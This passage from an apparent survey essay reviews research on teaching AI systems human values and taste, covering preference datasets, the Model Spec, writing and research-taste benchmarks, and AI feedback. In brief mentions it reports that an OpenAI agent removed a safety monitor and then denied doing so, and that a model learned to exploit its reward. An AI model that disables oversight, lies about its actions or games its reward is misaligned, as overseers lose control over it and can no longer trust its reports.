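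When people confirmed or removed guesses, the model was 4.5 percentage points more accurate at predicting their other choices than when it used choices alone. Letting people change the strength of the guesses added 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest when the model had seen only a few choices. The ten dimensions were useful even when people gave no feedback on them, since a model that used them was 8.1 points more accurate than one that used ten random directions in the same data.

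In a parallel experiment on choosing films, changing the strength of the guesses improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but confirming or removing them didn't improve it. People still preferred the summaries of their taste that came from confirming and removing guesses. This is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people readily accept a plausible account of their own choices. Someone's agreement that a system has understood her values is therefore weak evidence that it has.

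### Collecting verdicts, ratings, interviews and votes

The best-known attempt to learn from people's verdicts is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They fine-tuned a language model on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. It learned, for example, that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is acceptable, and that killing one to please your child is wrong. People who checked its verdicts on new cases agreed with up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when its prompt included no examples.

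Delphi's high agreement with people's judgements is good evidence that a model can learn to give verdicts without anyone stating the rules behind them. But agreement that high is only possible where most people already agree, and a single verdict on each case can't represent those who disagree. Delphi also only judged descriptions of actions, so its accuracy doesn't show that a model would behave well.

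For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about contentious subjects, and rate the replies. The project's main product was a dataset rather than a trained model. The dataset contains about 8,000 conversations and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) then found a limitation in data collected this way. They give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, nobody can express a preference for a religious one, however diverse the raters are.

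To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. They had selected three of the replies to represent different values on two scales, one from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Most people's average choices were near the middle, but every country had many people in each corner.

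The 21 models the researchers tested clustered around secular values and self-expression. In English, only 41% of people's scores fell within the range of values in the models' replies. When a model wrote four replies to one request, at least one was traditional just 15% of the time on average. The doctor's missing question was a similar problem. These figures are approximate because an AI judge scored the replies, and it was right about 80–91% of those the researchers had labelled themselves.

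The researchers' solution was to ask one model to write four replies that represented diverse values, instead of sampling four replies separately. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. Four standard training methods struggled to teach a model any of the values in the survey from separately sampled replies, including those in PRISM, but all four did much better with the deliberately varied replies. Replies from one model prompted for variety were more useful than replies from 21 models sampled in the usual way.

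Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. In 44% of cases, the annotators explained their choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so developers can see where people disagree. However, the variety in the replies still comes from a model. The model can produce a religious reply because its training data contains many, but it probably can't produce one that reflects a value people show only in how they treat each other.

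Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's values directly. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. It turned each answer into a "values card", which describes what a person with that value pays attention to when choosing. Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged whether one was wiser in that situation. The result is a moral graph, in which each link records a situation, a value and a second value that people consider wiser.

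Cards about what to pay attention to seem better suited to tacit judgement than rules about what to do. The graph can also give weight to experience without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. In the abortion case, values from women who had sought such advice often rose to the top. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair. These figures measure satisfaction with the process. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so we don't know whether it would improve a model's advice. The interviews also share the weakness of any method that asks people for their reasons.

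In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with the ones Anthropic had written for its own models. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

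The two models did about equally well on language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions. It also tended to reframe contentious questions positively instead of refusing to answer them. Among these projects, only this one showed the public's stated values measurably changing how a chatbot behaved. But people supplied only the principles, and a model applied them to particular cases during training. The process also left out statements that divided people, which may be where their values mattered most.

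### What annotators' choices reward

Developers often don't know what values their preference data contains. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out and applies it to seven widely used datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers. The method converts each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model then names each feature, for example "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers calculate how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

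| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, from a site where people compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
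| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Reddit, from votes on people's replies | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Developers often mix such datasets, but some of them reward opposite things. A refusal can help a reply in one dataset and hurt it in another, and jokes help on Reddit but hurt in PRISM. A model trained on the mixture may learn a compromise that none of the annotators would have chosen.

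The result for sustainability shows that treating preferences as values can be misleading. Three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, so a developer could be wrong to conclude that they don't care about the environment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the requests. People who asked for travel tips, for example, didn't want advice about eco-friendly hotels. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject everywhere, including in conversations about climate policy. Similarly, a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn never to admit uncertainty, which would be wrong when replying to the frightened man.

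These features correlate with people's choices, but they may not be what people were responding to. Still, 60% of the explanations that Community Alignment's annotators wrote matched at least one of the features found in the pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the other features. The features also accounted for about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the remaining third may be judgement that is hard to name, though some is probably detail that 32 features can't cover.

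In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had a language model propose written principles that would explain a set of choices, then tested the principles with AI annotators. Movva and colleagues, who later pursued the same goal with a different method, found over one and a half times as many significant preferences, including LMArena users' dislike of refusals, which the earlier method had missed.

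### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a bereaved person, one secular and one religious, and 60 prefer the secular reply. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices by scoring the secular reply ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the religious one. This score accurately summarises the votes, but a model that always picks the highest-scoring reply will write the secular one for all 100 people, including the 40 who preferred the religious one.

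Few people are always in the majority. If ten independent questions each divided people 60 to 40, only 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) would agree with the majority on all ten. A model that always gave the majority answer would match a person's own answers on six of the ten questions on average, while a model given each person's answers could match all ten.

Movva and colleagues measured how much individuals differed in Community Alignment. They assumed that each feature's effect on annotator *a* comes from a normal distribution:

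β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

Here β is the average effect and τ measures how much people vary around it. The feature that divided people most was whether a reply used paragraphs instead of bullet points. Paragraphs were unpopular overall, but τ was 0.42, nearly twice as high as for any other feature, and the researchers estimated that 18% of annotators preferred them. If preferences are normally distributed, these figures imply a β of about −0.38. A model trained on the average would therefore give everyone bullet points, including the people who prefer paragraphs.

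The researchers then let the effect of this one feature vary by annotator. With 16 conversations from each person, predictions of that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1%, a small gain but from adjusting only one feature. Predictions improved faster when the model was shown the conversations whose replies differed most in format than when conversations were chosen at random.

Personalisation is better suited to formatting preferences, such as the use of bullet points, than to political views. A model that learns each user's political leanings could end up telling everyone what they already believe, so Movva and colleagues recommend personalising only low-risk features. Other disagreements affect people outside the conversation. If someone asks for help hurting a neighbour, the answer affects the neighbour, who has no say in it.

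LMArena's users mostly chose replies that complied with harmful requests over ones that refused. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe reply in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. Movva and colleagues reversed the label on the 1,000 examples where this pattern was strongest, and the score rose to 46.2% without a measurable loss of performance on other tests. Their method found the examples, but the researchers had to decide that the users' choices were wrong, because the data could not show this. That decision was a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought unavoidable.

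### Writing the principles down

If developers have to make such assumptions anyway, they may do better to state them openly, which is a serious alternative to inferring values from choices. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argued that AI systems need a clear public framework for how they should behave. The company's own framework, the Model Spec, now consists largely of principles with explanations. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reports that OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models will often face situations that no instructions cover, and will need to understand people's intentions and values to judge those situations well.

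Written principles have advantages over preference data. A developer can write a principle about a situation that almost never comes up in conversations, and the public can read it and object. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the balance it struck. By contrast, people could object to LMArena's bias against refusals only after someone had found it. Principles can also counteract behaviour that approval rewards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should approach questions objectively unless a user asks for a particular perspective, and should not adopt one merely to please the user.

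The new Model Spec also addresses how to tell a wish from a mistake. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a user who wants to send an angry email and may regret it. The model would miss something important if it only followed the request, but if it privately decided what the user "really" wants, it would substitute its own judgement for theirs. It may therefore raise the possibility of regret, but should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. In effect, the model asks the user instead of inferring the answer from behaviour. This seems sensible for an email, though it is less useful when an agent has to act before anyone can reply.

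Getting a model to follow principles is harder than writing them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and it is exploring new ways to teach models the values behind it but has not yet published results. Constantin notes that the week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The incident shows that publishing principles isn't enough, though it doesn't show that teaching them fails.

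Principles also leave much of the judgement unstated. "Act with care" doesn't specify how blunt a model should be with a frightened patient, just as a chess maxim didn't specify when Ryle's player should apply it. The Model Spec therefore includes examples, and Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new ones are too easy. In those examples, several principles already support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

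The man with the cough would make a better example, because honesty and care seem to conflict. The doctor might write, "I can't promise it's nothing, but most coughs like yours are, and I'd like to listen to your chest tomorrow." She may be unable to explain why that sentence works when a longer, equally honest one would have frightened him. Developers could include her reply alongside the principles, with others she wrote to patients who needed a blunter answer.

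## Can creative judgement be captured in training data?

Writers often know that a sentence works without being able to say why. But recognising good work and producing it are different abilities. An editor may reliably pick the best of twenty drafts without being able to write any of them. To produce original work, a writer has to think of something that isn't in any of the existing drafts.

Researchers often test only whether a model can recognise good work, because that is easier to score than whether it can produce it. They show the model two stories or research proposals and check whether it picks the one that experts picked. A high score doesn't show that the model could write a good story. Recognising good work can still help a model produce it, since the model can generate many candidates and keep the best one. This only works if at least one candidate is good.

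### What writers' edits teach

An editor can spot and fix a fault without explaining either step, as when she deletes a sentence at the end of an AI-written story that tells readers what the heroine has learned. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by trained writers, who made about eight changes to each. These editors were trying to make the prose as good as they could, unlike ordinary users fixing an email. Each paragraph was scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The paper's reward model, trained on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs, picks the better of two paragraphs and scores each one.

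They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five existing datasets. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's o3 and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

| Test material | Judges | Trained on edits | o3 | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writing against human writing | Experts | 99.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Long pieces, some by AI | Experts | 80.6% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
| Other paragraphs from the edited collection | Experts | 72.6% | 41.4% | 56.5% |
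| Two pieces of human writing | Experts | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot replies | Crowd | 51.0% | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

The average overstates the reward model's ability because a system can score 100% on the easiest dataset just by detecting which text came from AI. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%. The reward model also did no better than guessing at predicting the crowd's votes. Professional writers and the public may like different things, or the votes may be noisy.

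Still, the edits corrected a weakness. GPT-4o averaged only 40.9%, largely because it preferred AI writing to human writing. In one example, a language model chose its own imitation over a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the edits to fine-tune models that find weak passages in a draft and rewrite them, and generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the version the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best. Imitating the editors therefore improved the drafts only slightly, and using the reward model to choose among the edited versions improved them more. The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed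 by more than one point.

Edits probably teach a model more about prose than about ideas, because someone who edits another writer's paragraph usually keeps its subject. When the researchers gave models a 30-word summary of what to write, a later version of the reward model gave their writing median scores between 4.8 and 6.6. With a summary of 150 to 200 words, the newest models scored about 7.0, which suggests that their choice of content had also lowered their scores. Trained writers scored 8.6 with the same long summaries, but this gap is weaker evidence because the researchers had added published human writing to the training data and given it high scores.

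### Models trained on an author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested production more directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

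The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the ebooks, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained each copy to predict the author's words from the description. They left out the passages that people and models would later have to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

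| AI system | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given instructions only | MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% |
| Given instructions only | MFA writers | Better written | 0.13 | 27% |
| Given instructions only | General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% |
| Given instructions only | General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 57% |
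| Fine-tuned on the books | MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned on the books | MFA writers | Better written | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned on the books | General readers | Closer to the author's style | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on the books | General readers | Better written | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the effects sound larger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, those odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is:

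odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, whereas ordinary odds of 8.16 to 1 would mean 89%. The MFA writers modestly preferred the quality of the fine-tuned models' writing, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%.

Fine-tuning still made a striking difference across authors. Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors and its writing for 28. Having more published text by an author didn't make the model better. Fine-tuning also removed habits that had given the AI away, such as clichés. Pangram identified 97% of the passages written from instructions alone as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

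This is good evidence that examples can transfer a style that people struggle to describe. Doctoral students in English literature had carefully described each author's style, but models given those descriptions and 20 excerpts didn't satisfy expert readers, while models fine-tuned on the author's complete works did. However, the comparison favoured the fine-tuned models, because the human writers had only the excerpts and whatever they had already read. The writers were also imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that the models would outdo the writers' own fiction or that of the imitated authors. The instructions also specified what should happen, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a story.

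Completed books don't count as human-in-the-loop data creation. Their authors shaped every sentence, but they finished before anyone made the training data and never corrected the models or wrote examples for them. The researchers chose the excerpts, and GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. The books are closer to recordings of a pilot who didn't know anyone would train a system to imitate her. If a finished record is detailed enough, style can apparently transfer without the person's further involvement. But unlike edits, a book doesn't show what the writer rejected.

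### Predicting what scientists will cite

Scientists need creative judgement to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and they leave a public record of what they find useful when they cite each other. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a training signal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

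The researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model.

| Test | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 58.1% → 77.3% | 69.7% → 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after that period | 64.7% → 80.9% | 71.7% → 83.1% |
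| Maths, after training only on computer science | 71.1% → 77.9% | 79.9% → 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 51.8% → 60.6% | 64.4% → 70.9% |
| Peer reviewers' scores for machine-learning papers | 65.3% → 79.4% | 76.8% → 88.5% |
| Online attention | 70.5% → 82.6% | 78.1% → 86.3% |

The models had learned something that applied to later papers and to fields outside their training data. They also improved by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on pairs about closely matched topics, so they weren't just recognising famous laboratories or fashionable subjects. But without this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test, about the same as the larger model. Much of what predicts citations may therefore already be in the text that general models learn from.

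Tong and colleagues argue, following David Hume, that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are an imperfect measure of that verdict because scientists also cite papers for reasons other than quality. A dataset may collect thousands of citations because everyone needs it, while a careful refutation may settle a question and soon be forgotten. Some important papers get few citations for years, and papers from 2025 had little time to collect any. *TastyBench*, a research update that measured taste by how quickly papers gain citations, also suggests that citations may be a flawed substitute for it.

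The researchers also trained a model to propose ideas. Given a paper, it generated several possible follow-up studies, which the citation model compared in pairs. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, three language models chose the larger model's ideas over its untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When an untrained model replaced the citation model in comparing ideas for the reward, the figure was 73.0%, so learning from citations accounted for only a small part of the improvement. No scientist judged or tested the ideas in this comparison.

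### Asking the experts directly

Experts can also judge a proposal before anyone has had a chance to cite it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

The experts often disagreed. Before discussion, estimated agreement between researchers from different pairs was 53%. It rose to 68% when the team used revised scores and only the judgements people were strongly confident in. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The team then kept only comparisons whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 comparisons, with estimated human agreement of 77%.

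The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. With 92 comparisons, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Models may have scored poorly partly because they give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions, where how well each answers its question matters less. Unlike the models, the researchers could also talk through their judgements and revise them. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

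As with the ratings that *HelpSteer2* dropped, removing the disputed comparisons made the labels more reliable but may have discarded the judgement of a researcher who was ahead of the others.

### Taste for a time and a community

Some disagreements about taste disappear once people specify whose taste they mean. A poster that suited the fashions of 2000 may look cluttered to designers of minimalist apps today. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which experts and models would compare two items, such as posters or book covers, by the standards of a stated period and community. Each pair would also appear with no instruction and with a deliberately misleading one, to show whether a model adjusts its judgement or always applies the same standard. This is a sensible way to test what Collins called collective tacit knowledge,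 such as the baker's sense of how far a loaf can depart from the ideal.

Wu and colleagues have not yet tested any of these conditions. They have run only a pilot without them, in which three experts judged 250 pairs, and it mostly showed how easily a test of taste can go wrong. The better item appeared first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program could get that score by always choosing the first item. Another program could score 91.2% by using a word in the filenames. After the researchers shuffled the order, all five models still got every brand, book and technology pair right, because those pairs were too easy. The models' scores differed only on the visual pairs, ranging from about 84% to 91%.

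### Seeing how the work turns out

Developers can also judge a decision by its results. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for points in AI agents' work on programming and machine-learning tasks where the agent could have gone in two directions. Sometimes two attempts at the same task split and only one succeeded. In other cases, an agent abandoned a failed direction and found one that worked. The researchers hid everything after the split and asked models which direction was better. No person had to label the answers because the outcomes showed which direction was better. Two reviewers who later saw the outcomes agreed with 98.8% of the labels when they had a clear preference.

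The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of the 502 questions correctly in both orders, where guessing would score 25%. The models' average accuracy was 62.3% when the work so far contained a decisive clue, but only 21.0% when the answer depended on substantial later work. Giving two models more time to reason made almost no difference.

Models can be trained to make this kind of judgement. Researchers told one copy of a model which direction had succeeded and had it write out its reasoning, then trained another copy to produce the same reasoning without knowing the answer. On questions from unfamiliar tasks, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When the trained model advised an agent on 41 programming tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct. However, the researchers had already found the decisions to advise on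 in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the model didn't have to notice that a decision mattered.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate program carries them out, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. If it reaches an expert's score with half the computing, it has twice the expert's taste by this measure. Across eight tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times as high as the best human attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

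Sherburn's models were given a problem and could learn from each experiment, whereas Baig and colleagues asked models to judge whether a whole project was worthwhile without any results. This difference may explain the near-random scores on safety proposals. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

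In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far short on specific approaches. The test scores proposals by their resemblance to what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count against a model.

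Results are a better standard than popularity when everyone agrees on what success means, such as a program passing its tests. Novels have no equivalent test, and developers can't wait fifty years to see whether people still read one.

### Whether preferences make outputs more alike

Original work has to differ from what already exists, and training on preferences can work against this. Suppose a model begins a story with a storm half the time and with a quarrel half the time, and 60% of annotators prefer the storm. As with the secular and religious replies, the majority's choice then scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher. If developers train the model fully on these scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model, the result is:

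new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/λ)

If λ is 1, the model opens with a storm 60% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. If λ is 0.1, the storm becomes about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as likely as the quarrel, so the model opens with it 98% of the time, even though the annotators only mildly preferred it.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar models' answers are, using 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as a river or a weaver. These figures describe finished models, which also learned from much of the same text, so they don't show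 how much of the similarity came from preference training.

Language models can also make people's own work more alike. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* cites studies in which people who used language models had more detailed ideas, but their ideas differed less from other people's. Writers may be pleased with the help even though readers get less variety.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes part of the problem to annotators' preference for familiar text, and proposes a simple remedy: the user asks for several stories instead of one, along with the model's estimate of how likely each would be. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was when requested directly. The method is similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used to get replies reflecting different values, and its success suggests that preference training hides much of a model's variety without destroying it.

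Variety is useful only if someone can recognise which unusual results are good. *Artificial Hivemind* also collected judgements from 25 people on each of many answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed. So a publisher looking for an unusual story can't count on a reward model trained on average preferences to find it, and may do better to have one editor with distinctive taste read the candidates.

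## When can AI feedback or trial and error replace the person?

The simplest argument against richer human input is that experts, such as doctors and editors with distinctive taste, are expensive. A stronger argument is that a system that learns by copying people may also copy their limits. Developers might be able to replace the expert in two ways. If a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, the system can try things nobody would have demonstrated and keep whatever works. If no such check exists, developers can ask another AI model to judge the result.

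### Trial and error without demonstrations

The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017. An earlier version had started by imitating strong players, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned from the results of millions of games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at playing.

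People still supplied the rules of Go, which define the legal moves and determine who wins. They also chose a game that a program can play millions of times without hurting anyone. There are no equivalent rules for determining whether a program has answered a frightened patient well.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to reasoning in language. They argued that human demonstrations can limit a model because people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that produced them. This is a problem of tacit knowledge, since a neat proof omits much of what the mathematician did, just as the photographs of Gold omitted how he walked.

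They therefore trained a model called R1-Zero with no demonstrations of reasoning. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final answers to maths problems and ran tests on computer code. A correct answer earned a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the right format. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

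advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from, so this method also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, in which it produced more than five million answers. The final score was well above the average for human competitors. Its answers became longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples chosen to show this.

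R1-Zero still depended on people, who had written its questions and tests and most of the 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books in its earlier training. That text included a lot of maths and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a debate about whether trial-and-error training teaches new reasoning or mostly draws out abilities the model already had. In one study it cites, even random rewards improved a model's maths. If the second view is right, R1-Zero owed much of its skill to people who did not know they were teaching it, like the novelists whose books Chakrabarty and colleagues used.

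R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at general writing. To make the final model, R1, the researchers started over with thousands of examples of more conversational, human-like reasoning, then trained the model in several more stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
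| Chinese maths olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4 | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The drop in maths is weak evidence that human habits harm reasoning. The model in the middle column had apparently not yet gone through the long period of trial and error, and the researchers attributed the drop to the small number of examples. But R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The examples improved readability and instruction following, which R1-Zero's reward for correct answers had not measured.

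For requests with no correct answer, such as writing tasks, DeepSeek used human annotation to create examples and used a reward model to judge helpfulness. It used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because the model learned to exploit these rewards when trained on them for longer.

### Replacing the annotator with an AI judge

The reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 preference pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged. This is AI feedback, in which a model does the annotator's job. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical method. The judging model reads instructions, a request and two responses, and may write out its reasoning. The researchers then take the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average the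 results, because models often favour a response for its position. The resulting label might be 60% for one response and 40% for the other. A reward model trains on these labels as it would on people's.

In Constitutional AI, a well-known version of AI feedback, developers write a short list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and an AI judge uses them to compare responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this involves a trade-off. Developers spend less on annotators but depend on their own choice of principles and on whatever the judge learned in training.

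Lee and colleagues compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels in otherwise similar ways. Human evaluators liked the two equally for summaries and helpful conversation. They rated 88% of the responses from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels. Yet the reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately, at 74% on summaries compared with 79%. A less accurate reward model can therefore still train an equally good language model, at least on tasks like these.

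*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. Suppose each label equals the true quality of a response plus a fixed bias *b* and random noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of *k* independent labels is:

b² + σ²/k

In an invented example, people's labels have a bias of 0.1 and noise of 1, while an AI judge's have a bias of 0.3 and noise of 0.2. A single AI label has an error of 0.13, compared with 1.01 for a single human label. With 12 labels from each, the errors are equal. With 100, people's error is 0.02 and the AI's is still 0.09. Cheap AI labels can therefore be the best choice for a small project, but their bias limits accuracy however many are collected.

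Agreement between AI judges doesn't show that their bias is small. *TaP* (2025) found that AI annotators agreed with each other over 90% of the time, while people agreed nearly 80% of the time. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as the two models in the anchoring experiment may have.

A more recent comparison was less favourable to AI feedback. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added preference pairs from public datasets to a reward model's training data. The model's average score on a range of tests rose by 0.1 points when AI judges alone decided which pairs to keep, and by 2.3 points when people decided. The researchers then varied what they gave the human annotators.

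| What annotators used | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict rules for checking | 74.2 |

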